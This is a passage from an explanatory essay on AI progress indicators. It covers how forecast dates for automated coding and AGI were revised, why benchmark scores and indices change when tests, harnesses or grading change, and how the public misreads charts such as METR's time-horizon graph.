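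The people answering may also have changed. About 1,800 had forecast on the easier question by July, and a median can move because newcomers disagree with earlier forecasters, even if nobody changes their mind. The published date doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Metaculus could help by separately reporting how much people who forecast on both dates changed their forecasts.

### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

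One of the project's simpler methods uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It assumes that the uplift minus one, the part due to AI, keeps doubling at a constant rate:

months until an Automated Coder = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Here u is the present uplift, U is the uplift that corresponds to an Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time in months. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. The part of the uplift due to AI (the uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. These estimates therefore give May 2028 for an Automated Coder.

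Nobody knows the present uplift well. The next table changes only that number.

| Estimate of present uplift | Uplift | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Upper value from a METR study | 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2 | May 2028 |
| Average in an Anthropic staff survey | 4 | September 2027 |

METR thinks its result was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Lifland and colleagues think Anthropic's staff probably overestimate the effect. Lifland and colleagues also use METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, and each of them decides how much weight to give each method.

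Forecast dates can change because of new evidence or new assumptions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the median for full coding automation three to five years later, mainly because the team had changed how it modelled the automation of AI research. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in measured time horizons. Another was that Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him enough that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

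The November update followed an assessment of Anthropic by METR, which estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In their most aggressive model forecast, published less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

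Lifland and colleagues' extrapolations give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several use data about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up of Anthropic's progress between 1.3-fold and threefold, and a value near the bottom of that range would remove much of the reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they warn that the modelling may contain errors.

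In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees that the dates should move earlier but gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. He thinks many people should have reacted months earlier to what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. His criticism suggests that the November change was large partly because forecasters had been slow to use earlier evidence.

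### Headlines about changing dates

The AI Futures Project became widely known through *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research in 2027 and rapidly improves itself. JD Vance, the American vice-president, referred to the scenario in a May 2025 interview about competition with China, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

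Many readers took the year in the title of *AI 2027* as the authors' prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a member of the team, explained at publication that 2027 was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. His median was already 2028, and other members had later medians. A forecaster can think 2027 the most likely year and still expect the event to come later, if the later years together have more than half the probability.

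Newspapers left out this distinction when they covered the project's new model in January 2026. HotNews.ro, relaying a Guardian article, reported that the forecast for fully autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s and that superintelligence was now forecast for 2034. The Croatian site tportal ran the headline *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?").

Lifland and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objected that the Guardian and several other newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median. The newspapers had also attributed the model's default result to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's estimates. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. These delays were substantial but much smaller than the coverage suggested.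 Lifland and colleagues accepted some responsibility because they had not displayed their old medians or new mode prominently.

In November, news coverage gave an earlier date. In the headline of an article by Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, the American defence news site Defense One reported that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". "May" and "as soon as" convey uncertainty, but a person who remembered 2034 from January would think that experts had brought superintelligence seven years closer in ten months. A forecaster could prevent this misunderstanding by publishing the old and new medians for the same event side by side, with the range and the condition in the same image.

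### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. They concluded in February 2026 that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75% in July after more data came in. The result depends on how they average. Weighting each category of prediction equally produced figures of 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

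The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% relied heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of what *AI 2027* predicted. A reply in the newsletter points out that AI companies' revenue has since overtaken the scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment that the acceleration due to AI, the measure most important to the scenario's story, was five months ahead of the forecast. It had appeared to be behind less than a year earlier.

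Other forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on a mathematics benchmark and a general knowledge benchmark, and he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to about 2050. FRI said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

Naam compares benchmarks with results inside OpenAI and Google and concludes that *AI 2027* and similar forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Anthropic has not released equally detailed data, and the November forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate for Anthropic. The two sides may therefore disagree partly because they are looking at different companies. Success rates on Anthropic's own research tasks, in the form that OpenAI publishes, would be the most useful evidence for deciding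 between them.

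## Why an indicator falls, and how to revise it

An indicator of AI progress can fall while AI systems improve, just as a forecast date can move later in a year of rising test scores. It may fall because researchers discover that a goal involves more work than they had thought, because the publisher changes the tests, or because the systems have become worse. Publishers have to find out which happened, because each requires a different correction.

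### When known work grows faster than solved work

Suppose a goal has 80 known sub-problems of equal size and researchers have solved 40 of them, so the indicator stands at 50%. Over the next year they solve 10 more but also discover 45 new ones. They have now solved 50 of 125, and the indicator falls to 40%. This happens whenever known work grows by a larger proportion than solved work, and here known work grew by 56% and solved work by 25%.

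How easily the percentage falls depends on its current value. Let r be the number of new problems researchers discover for each one they solve. The percentage falls if r is larger than the number of known problems divided by the number solved.

| Current reading | The reading falls if r is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 1.25 |
| 99% | 1.01 |

In the example, r was 4.5. An indicator close to 100% should fall more easily than one at 50%, because little unsolved work remains to offset a discovery.

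A percentage can also mislead people while it rises. Suppose r is 0.9, again starting from 40 of 80. Each solution reduces the number of unsolved problems by only 0.1, so finishing will take 400 more solutions, ten times the 40 unsolved problems listed at the start. After 100 more solutions, the indicator stands at 82% (140 of 170), but researchers have done only 32% of the work the goal will eventually need (140 of 440 solutions).

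In *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023), Steve Newman argued that AGI is a goal of this kind, as are self-driving cars and a cure for cancer. People can see the full size of such a problem only after they have solved parts of it. For example, a self-driving car's makers can't learn how it copes with windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and it won't cover enough miles to meet fire engines until it can cope with rubbish. Newman thought the finish line for AGI was receding almost as fast as researchers approached it, which corresponds to an r just below 1.

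His main evidence was the delay in self-driving cars. By 2023, cars from the American companies Waymo and Cruise had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. But he judged that they were still not ready for general use, 16 years after promising results in a race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Some obstacles were hard to foresee. For example, people put traffic cones on the cars' bonnets to confuse them, and one Cruise car stopped in wet concrete.

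Newman concluded that forecasts based on what AI can already do tend to be too optimistic. He also thought that the tests AI was passing in 2023 were too similar to count as many separate achievements. A new employee could have done any of them in the first five minutes on the job, without background knowledge of the company. Each consisted of steps that took a few minutes and needed no revision.

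### Newman's argument since 2023

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxi service in December 2024, but by 2025 Waymo was selling rides without a driver in several American cities. Driverless taxis were therefore achievable, at least for a company that chooses where its cars operate. Driving anywhere in any weather is a larger goal. A progress percentage for self-driving cars would depend heavily on which goal the publisher chose.

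In AI, Newman's point about short tasks is much weaker now. METR put the 50% time horizon of GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, at a few minutes, and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. His point about background knowledge has held up better. He wrote that he knew of no argument that larger models would acquire long-term memory, and more than two years later GPT-5 still got zero for long-term memory storage in the ten-domain score.

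Newman's own forecast moved earlier. In 2023 he expected AGI to take decades. By about the start of 2025, in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he described a slow and a fast scenario. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, AI has had no earth-shaking effect by 2035. Even in the fast scenario, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

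He also listed signs that would distinguish the two. If AGI were only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. They included:

- superhuman scores on very hard benchmarks such as FrontierMath;
- reasoning methods that work on tasks without clear right answers;
- widespread use of agents that work for hours in open settings such as the internet;
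- at least one breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models, preferably one that lets models keep learning.

The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier fits the fast scenario. METR's finding in November 2026 that none of the evaluations designed by AI models was useful fits the slow scenario, in which AI does well mainly on self-contained tasks with easily checked answers. A list like this is more informative than a percentage because readers can see which parts of the forecast are failing.

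### Moving the goalposts

Newman defends critics who say, as soon as a machine passes a test of intelligence, that the test never measured intelligence. AI researchers often complain that these critics are moving the goalposts. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess, since everyone who could play chess had it. They had to build chess programs to learn that it didn't. Newman thinks people learned something similar from GPT-4, which passed biology exams that most people would have expected to require much more reasoning.

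This defence is plausible for chess, but it could excuse any change. Someone who never wanted to admit progress could call every test incomplete as soon as a machine passed it. It therefore matters whether people said beforehand what passing the test would mean.

The ARC Prize Foundation did this for its ARC-AGI benchmarks. In January 2025, ARC Prize (2025) announced that future versions would focus on the remaining gap between people and AI in basic abilities. When it launched the third version, it warned that a saturated score would not prove AGI. It kept to that position after Astra's results in September and did not claim that Astra was AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and no single set of games could show that a system has that ability.

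ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also records a failed prediction. The foundation had expected people to keep solving games in fewer actions than AI, but Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. Critics and publishers who change their goal should likewise keep the old one in the record, marked as reached.

A benchmark series can't show the distance to AGI if its designers fill each new version with tasks that people find easy and current AI cannot do. Scores on each new version will start near zero however much AI has improved.

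### Harder tests: the three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of puzzles in which a model must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions.

| Version | Launch | Early AI score | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 5% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |

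Astra's scores on the first two versions come from OpenAI's own launch table. ARC Prize (2026) gave the best AI score on the third version at that version's launch as 0.26%, while *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) gives 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6.

After its 2025 contest, ARC Prize reported 54% on ARC-AGI-2 for a system built by the company Poetiq. In February 2026 it verified 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. An indicator that always used the newest version of the benchmark would have fallen from about 85% to less than 1% in March 2026, although no AI system had become worse.

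The human scores also need careful interpretation. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, explains that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private test of ARC-AGI-1 and together solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each task, and the foundation kept only tasks that at least two had solved. "Humans score 100%" thus means that each task was solved by at least one person.

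The average person scores far below 100% on ARC-AGI-3 because the scoring compares the number of actions with a human baseline. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scores 48% on the public games. If the private games are similar, Astra's 62.7% is above the average person's score, though few readers would guess that from "humans 100%, Astra 62.7%".

### The same model on two harnesses

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

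| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

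OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness at the time discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, therefore had to work out the game again at each step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

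Neither harness is clearly the correct one. OpenAI argues that its settings match how people use its models. ARC Prize wants to compare companies under equal conditions and thinks a future AGI should succeed without special help. A company choosing a product will care more about OpenAI's setup, while someone measuring the change between two models needs the same harness for both.

Many reports mixed scores from the two harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the most widely shared comparison was between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had published this comparison too. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels, so readers can compare scores from the same harness.

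### Errors in tests and grading

A publisher may also have to correct a score because the test contained errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that fixed errors in 42% of its problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. A model that had solved 20 problems in that tier, all of which stayed in the set, would have gone from 40% to 47% without solving any more.

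OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified found flaws that could make scores too low or too high. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, so a model could lose up to 16 points of its total score despite solving the problems correctly. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. Without an estimate of both effects, it is unclear whether a corrected score would be higher or lower than the reported one.

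Grading can also be wrong. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave programs in one of its coding tests 60 seconds to run, and counted correct but slow ones as failures. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds. In August, it had also changed the AI models that grade three other tests and adopted a corrected version of a banking test. Most models' totals moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between some neighbouring models on the leaderboard.

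Some revisions come without an explanation. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication, according to TNW. The hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, while the published page listed it as over 99.9%. ARC Prize's table has 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the better of two valid results, but readers could not have known that from the page.

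Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University call it "benchmaxxing" when a company repeats a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, as developers finalize the model and its harness. He suggests requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. That seems a reasonable minimum, and it would help honest companies most.

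### From 61 to 53 in under a week

On its release day, 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same score, and Claude Fable 5.1 led with 66. Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.1.1 with 4.2 the next day. By 9 September, it had moved to version 4.3 and was giving Astra 53, level with Fable 5.1 and six points ahead of Sol. Its post that day doesn't mention Astra's earlier score of 61.

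The difference came from new tests. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that the best models had saturated, and added GDP.pdf, on which Astra scored 33%. If a model scores 95% on an old test and 33% on its replacement, and each counts for 10% of the index, the swap alone lowers the total by about six points.

Astra also did better than Sol on the new tests. It scored 19 points higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10% and so raised Astra's index score by 1.9 points relative to Sol's. Astra's rate of invented answers was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol, which added another two points at a weight of 5%. Version 4.3 also removed a banking test on which Astra had done worse than Sol.

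The timing looks suspicious, since the old version had just put a much-publicised new model level with its predecessor. Artificial Analysis says it had planned the changes for months as part of version 5, but held them back to keep the index stable through several major launches. It also wanted more tests with private questions, which developers cannot train on. These are good reasons for the new tests, but a publisher who picks tests after seeing a surprising result can unintentionally favour the ranking it expects. The publisher could avoid this doubt by announcing the next set of tests before a major launch.

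OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* still reproduces the company's earlier description of Astra's performance as similar to Sol's. A reader who found both this text and the 9 September post could reasonably conclude that one was wrong, although each matched the version in use when the company wrote it.

Artificial Analysis's score for Claude Fable 5 fell even further, from 64.9 at its launch in June to 60 in July, after version 4.1, and 50 in September, on version 4.3. The company changes the index often, and lists ten versions between September 2025 and November 2026. Version 4.0, which VentureBeat covered in January for dropping three well-known tests, contained ten tests, none of which remains in its original form in version 5.0.1. Astra scored 57 on that version in November. Someone who recorded Astra's scores of 61, 53 and 57 over those three months would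 see a fall and a partial recovery in a model that had not changed.

### Finding the cause of a fall

The order of the checks matters, because the early ones are cheap and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. *Did the publisher score the same model again?* If an unchanged model has a new score, the cause lies in the measurement. Astra's fall from 61 to 53 says nothing about whether AI got worse.
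2. *Did the tests change?* This includes the questions, weights, harness and graders, as well as the statistical method. METR's correction of March 2026 was a change of method.
3. *Did the definition change?* A percentage of the way to AGI will usually fall if the publisher raises the goal from an average adult to an expert, or adds physical skills.
4. *Did known work grow?* The publisher can find out by recalculating the percentage on the old list. In the opening example, researchers have solved 50 of the original 80 problems, so the old indicator would have risen to 62.5%.
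5. *Did the systems get worse?* We should accept this only if newer systems do worse on the same tests under the same conditions, and by more than chance would explain.

Some declines are real. On GDPval-AA v2, which tests economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations, Astra's rating was about 45 Elo points below Sol's. Artificial Analysis noticed that Astra took 24 turns per task compared with Sol's 45, so it may have put less work into each task. An indicator built on GDPval-AA alone would have been right to fall, even though Astra improved on most other kinds of work.

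Several causes can act at once. If a publisher changes the tests in the same month that a new model comes out, readers can separate the two effects only by comparing older models' scores on both versions of the tests.

### Revising the figure

Once the publisher knows the cause, the revision takes four steps:

1. *Name the version beside every score.* "Astra scores 53" is incomplete, while "53 on version 4.3" lets a reader find the right comparison. Raschka's gallery of language models stores the date of each index score for the same reason.
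2. *Score old models on the new scale.* METR did this when it enlarged its task suite in January 2026. If a developer has withdrawn a model, it is better to leave a gap than to guess.
3. *Keep the old series.* The old values should stay on the page under their own version name, even if the publisher stops adding to them. Otherwise nobody can check an earlier claim.
4. *State the cause and the size of the change.* Artificial Analysis did this well for its August patch, when it listed the new graders, the typical movement and the largest one.

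Applying these steps to the opening example gives a reading of 32% for last year on the new list (40 of 125 problems), assuming that none of the newly discovered problems had already been solved. The publisher can then report a rise from 32% to 40%, rather than a fall from 50%, and explain that the goal turned out to be larger than the original figure implied.

Skipping the second step and converting old scores with a single ratio can give inaccurate results. Astra went from 61 to 53, so the ratio would be 53/61, or 0.87. The table compares every old score multiplied by this ratio with the actual score.

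| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Old score × 0.87 | Actual score, version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 55 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 53 | 47 |

The ratio gives scores that are four points too high for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and six too high for Sol. Using Sol's ratio instead would put Astra at 47. Averaging several ratios would reduce the typical error, but no formula that uses only the old total can be right for every model, because Astra and Sol had the same score on the old version and different scores on the new one. Astra also overtook Opus 5, and multiplying both scores by the same positive number can't change their order.

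The conversion fails because each total combines different strengths, and the new tests depend on a different mix. The Epoch Capabilities Index handles new tests better because it starts from the individual results. Someone who has only the published totals should start a new line on the chart, mark the break, and show both scores for every model that has them.

### Indicators that can only rise

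Some publishers avoid awkward revisions by never lowering the figure, as Thompson has done with his countdown. This is correct for some quantities, such as the best result so far, which can fall only if that result was wrong. Similarly, a model that could solve a puzzle last year can still solve it if someone has kept a copy of the model.

An indicator that depends on judgement can drift too high if its publisher only ever raises it. Suppose a publisher reviews an indicator 20 times during a period without any real progress, and each review errs by one point, equally often up and down. If the publisher makes all the changes, the errors roughly cancel out. If it makes only the upward ones, the indicator ends up about ten points too high. Readers also learn less from each rise, because the publisher would not have reported a fall.

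A publisher can make the opposite mistake by looking only for new obstacles. Newman's argument makes this mistake more likely, but many problems have turned out easier than experts expected. As the previous section described, forecasters badly underestimated progress on mathematics and general knowledge tests in 2022. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score on the Standard harness rose from below 1% to 62.7% in just over five months.

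ARC Prize's failed prediction suggests that an indicator may need revising when problems counted separately turn out to overlap. ARC Prize had treated working out a game and playing it in few actions as separate difficulties for AI. It now reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules, so the two difficulties were closer to one. If researchers have solved 40 of 80 problems and then find that 20 of the others need no separate solution, the total drops to 60 and the indicator should rise from 50% to 67%.

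Both patterns can hold at once because they concern different kinds of goal. Developers can work through a benchmark's fixed list of tasks faster than forecasters expect, while people can keep finding parts of AGI they had overlooked because it has no fixed list. Newman allowed for this in 2023 when he warned that AI might master particular tasks unexpectedly soon because those tasks didn't need general intelligence. At each revision, a publisher should therefore look for items to merge or delete as carefully as for items to add.

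## How general readers understand the figure

Readers can misunderstand a figure even when its publisher has calculated and revised it correctly. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested what members of the public believe after seeing a chart of AI progress or a set of benchmark scores. The closest evidence comes from press coverage of METR's time-horizon chart and from experiments on other topics, mainly pandemics, official statistics and hurricanes.

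### How people received METR's chart

The chart has reached an audience far beyond the researchers it was meant for. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford says in The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* that METR's evaluations have "escaped containment" from Silicon Valley. Witkin quotes Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who described the chart as many people's introduction to the idea that AI will be a big deal.

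The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of the same feature, reports that optimists use the chart to claim that AGI is close, while people worried about safety use it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. Some chief executives have changed their companies' strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments. The chart does not measure how close AGI or catastrophe is, or whether AI could replace a department.

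The misreadings began with METR's first paper in 2025. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that social media posts had applied a result about software to tasks in general, and that none of the posts he saw discussed whether this was justified. Second Thoughts, in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, objected to the widespread claim that the study had confirmed AGI within five years. It argued that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

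In February 2026, MIT Technology Review called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, told the magazine that he expected hype to "strip out all the caveats". The journalist Derek Thompson reports that Kwa's colleague Sydney Von Arx also said people were reading too much into the graph.

Some people who explained the chart to others misread it themselves. Banyan Hill's *The Future of Work Just Changed*, an investment newsletter, told its readers that METR measures how long AI can keep working before it makes mistakes, and called this AI's "attention span". METR measures how long the task would take a person. AInauten's *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, an online summary with the same title as the February article, describes a different chart, a bar chart of hacking and self-replication tasks, and attributes the misunderstanding to people who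 don't read the footnotes.

Readers can get different impressions of METR's November update depending on which result a writer selects. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' post begins with capabilities "improving rapidly", while Newsroom America's headline, *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), emphasizes the lag. The summary reports that no AI-designed evaluation was useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such design tasks in a year. Readers need both findings to understand the level of capability and how quickly it is improving.

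### Exponential growth and logarithmic axes

Most people badly underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth*, Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) gave people a pollution index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for its value five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the previous one, so the answer is about 22,000. Commonly, two-thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth did not help.

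Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found a similar error among Americans who estimated the spread of the coronavirus in March 2020. In their experiments, people warned about the error gave higher estimates.

Suppose an AI time horizon has risen from 6 to 12 hours in four months. Someone who expects it to gain another six hours every four months will forecast a horizon of 30 hours a year from now. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will be 96 hours.

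In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3 hours from the public, 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened.

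The public was too pessimistic, but this may not have been because they misunderstood exponential growth. Starting from 1.5 hours in April, METR's older trend of doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours by the end of December, while doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours. All three groups' answers are close to 3.4 hours, so many of them may have been using the older trend.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* blames "exponential blindness" for repeated underestimates of AI progress. Its example is a preprint in which University of Pennsylvania researchers argued that METR's trend was an S-curve about to flatten. On the same day, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend. But an S-curve looks exponential until it starts to bend, so a couple of new models can't rule one out. A publisher who teaches readers to expect exponential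 growth should also tell them that the trend may end.

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, on which every doubling takes up the same height. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) tested how well people understand such axes in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. They randomly assigned about 2,000 Americans to see the same data on coronavirus deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic axis. Asked which of two weeks had more deaths, about 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with about 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made worse predictions.

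The two groups also had different policy preferences, but this result may not generalize. In a Canadian survey experiment from the same year, Sevi and colleagues found that the choice of axis did not affect support for confinement.

On a linear axis, though, all early AI progress would be invisible and the uncertain latest value would dominate the chart. If the chart were 10 centimetres high and ended at 12 hours, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes would be half a millimetre above zero. Romano and colleagues suggest that publishers who want a logarithmic scale show a linear one as well. A sentence such as "the length doubles about every four months" can also help readers who don't know how to read a logarithmic axis.

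### Ranges and warnings

Publishers sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting the number. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with a total of 5,780 participants, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics on subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. A numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while a verbal statement that the number was uncertain reduced it more.

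This supports printing "5 to 66 hours" beside METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 instead of calling it "highly uncertain". But the top of that range is 13 times the bottom, and ranges in official statistics are seldom that wide. Readers might react less calmly to it than they did to a range around an unemployment figure.

Readers can also misunderstand a range. The US National Hurricane Center's maps show a widening cone that should contain the path of a storm's centre about two-thirds of the time. Broad and colleagues (2007) studied how Florida residents interpreted the cone during the 2004 hurricane season. Many focused on the line down the middle, and some thought that places outside the cone were safe. The forecast line for Hurricane Charley ran towards Tampa, but the storm came ashore farther south, around Punta Gorda. Many people there were surprised, although the area was inside the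 cone.

Readers could misread METR's range in the same ways, by remembering only "12 hours" or by treating 66 hours as a limit on what the model can do. They also can't tell from the range how much shorter the horizon might be for office work.

General warnings probably do less than their writers hope. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) compared people who saw different warnings about the risks of AI health information with people who saw none. The warnings reduced trust in the language models on every scale, including willingness to follow their advice. But people with and without warnings were about equally confident in their decisions about whether to rely on the models. A line such as "benchmarks have limitations" under an indicator could similarly make readers more suspicious without helping them interpret the number.

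### What the public believes about AI

Most surveys don't measure whether the public overestimates or underestimates AI, so this is hard to establish. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 38% of respondents had at least some trust in language models' answers about personal relationships, a lower share than for most other topics. Regular users were more trusting, which could mean that they trust the models too much or that they have learned what the models do well. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a Swedish survey of 1,026 people about future effects, such as mass unemployment and superintelligence, so their answers can't be checked yet.

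*Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) asked 200 American adults to rate the social abilities of current AI agents. Finding out whether these ratings are too high would require testing agents on the same abilities.

An experiment by Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) suggests that the error depends on the task. The researchers showed people how a language model had answered one question and asked whether it would answer another correctly, collecting about 19,000 judgements across 79 tasks. People expected a model that did well on one question to do well on others that seemed related, as a person would. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could therefore do worse on the questions people chose to give it. Readers may generalise in the same way from a single impressive score.

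Expectations also affect how people judge a model after using it. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that changes in users' impressions depended on whether the model met their expectations, rather than on the quality of what they produced with it. Users also found the differences between models harder to notice than leaderboard rankings implied. So we can't rely on people's experience with AI to correct a misleading ranking.

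Some beliefs hardly respond to a published number. In a March 2024 experiment, Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told randomly chosen groups of Americans that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that the groups given nearer dates were not significantly more alarmed. Publishers who move a clock or forecast date closer may therefore fail to create the urgency they want. But the experiment measured worry about jobs, and a reader can learn a date accurately without becoming more worried.

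*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered for June 2026, may add to this. It assigned people to different videos and measured their expectations about work and income, but it was not designed to test whether they could read a chart.

### Four steps for presenting a figure

The evidence supports four steps, although nobody has tested them together on an AI indicator.

1. *State the question that the figure answers.* "How long are the software tasks that AI can complete?" leaves less room for error than "AI time horizon". The heading should also make clear whether the figure concerns level, speed or distance.
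2. *Put the range and conditions beside the figure.* The success rate and the type of task matter most for a time horizon. They belong inside the image because, as Witkin notes, people constantly repost screenshots of METR's chart, and a caption on the original web page will be lost.
3. *Show one success and one failure that readers can picture.* Both should come from the same model at about the same date. This step responds to people's habit of generalising from a single result, and a failure close to the success will do this better than an exotic one.
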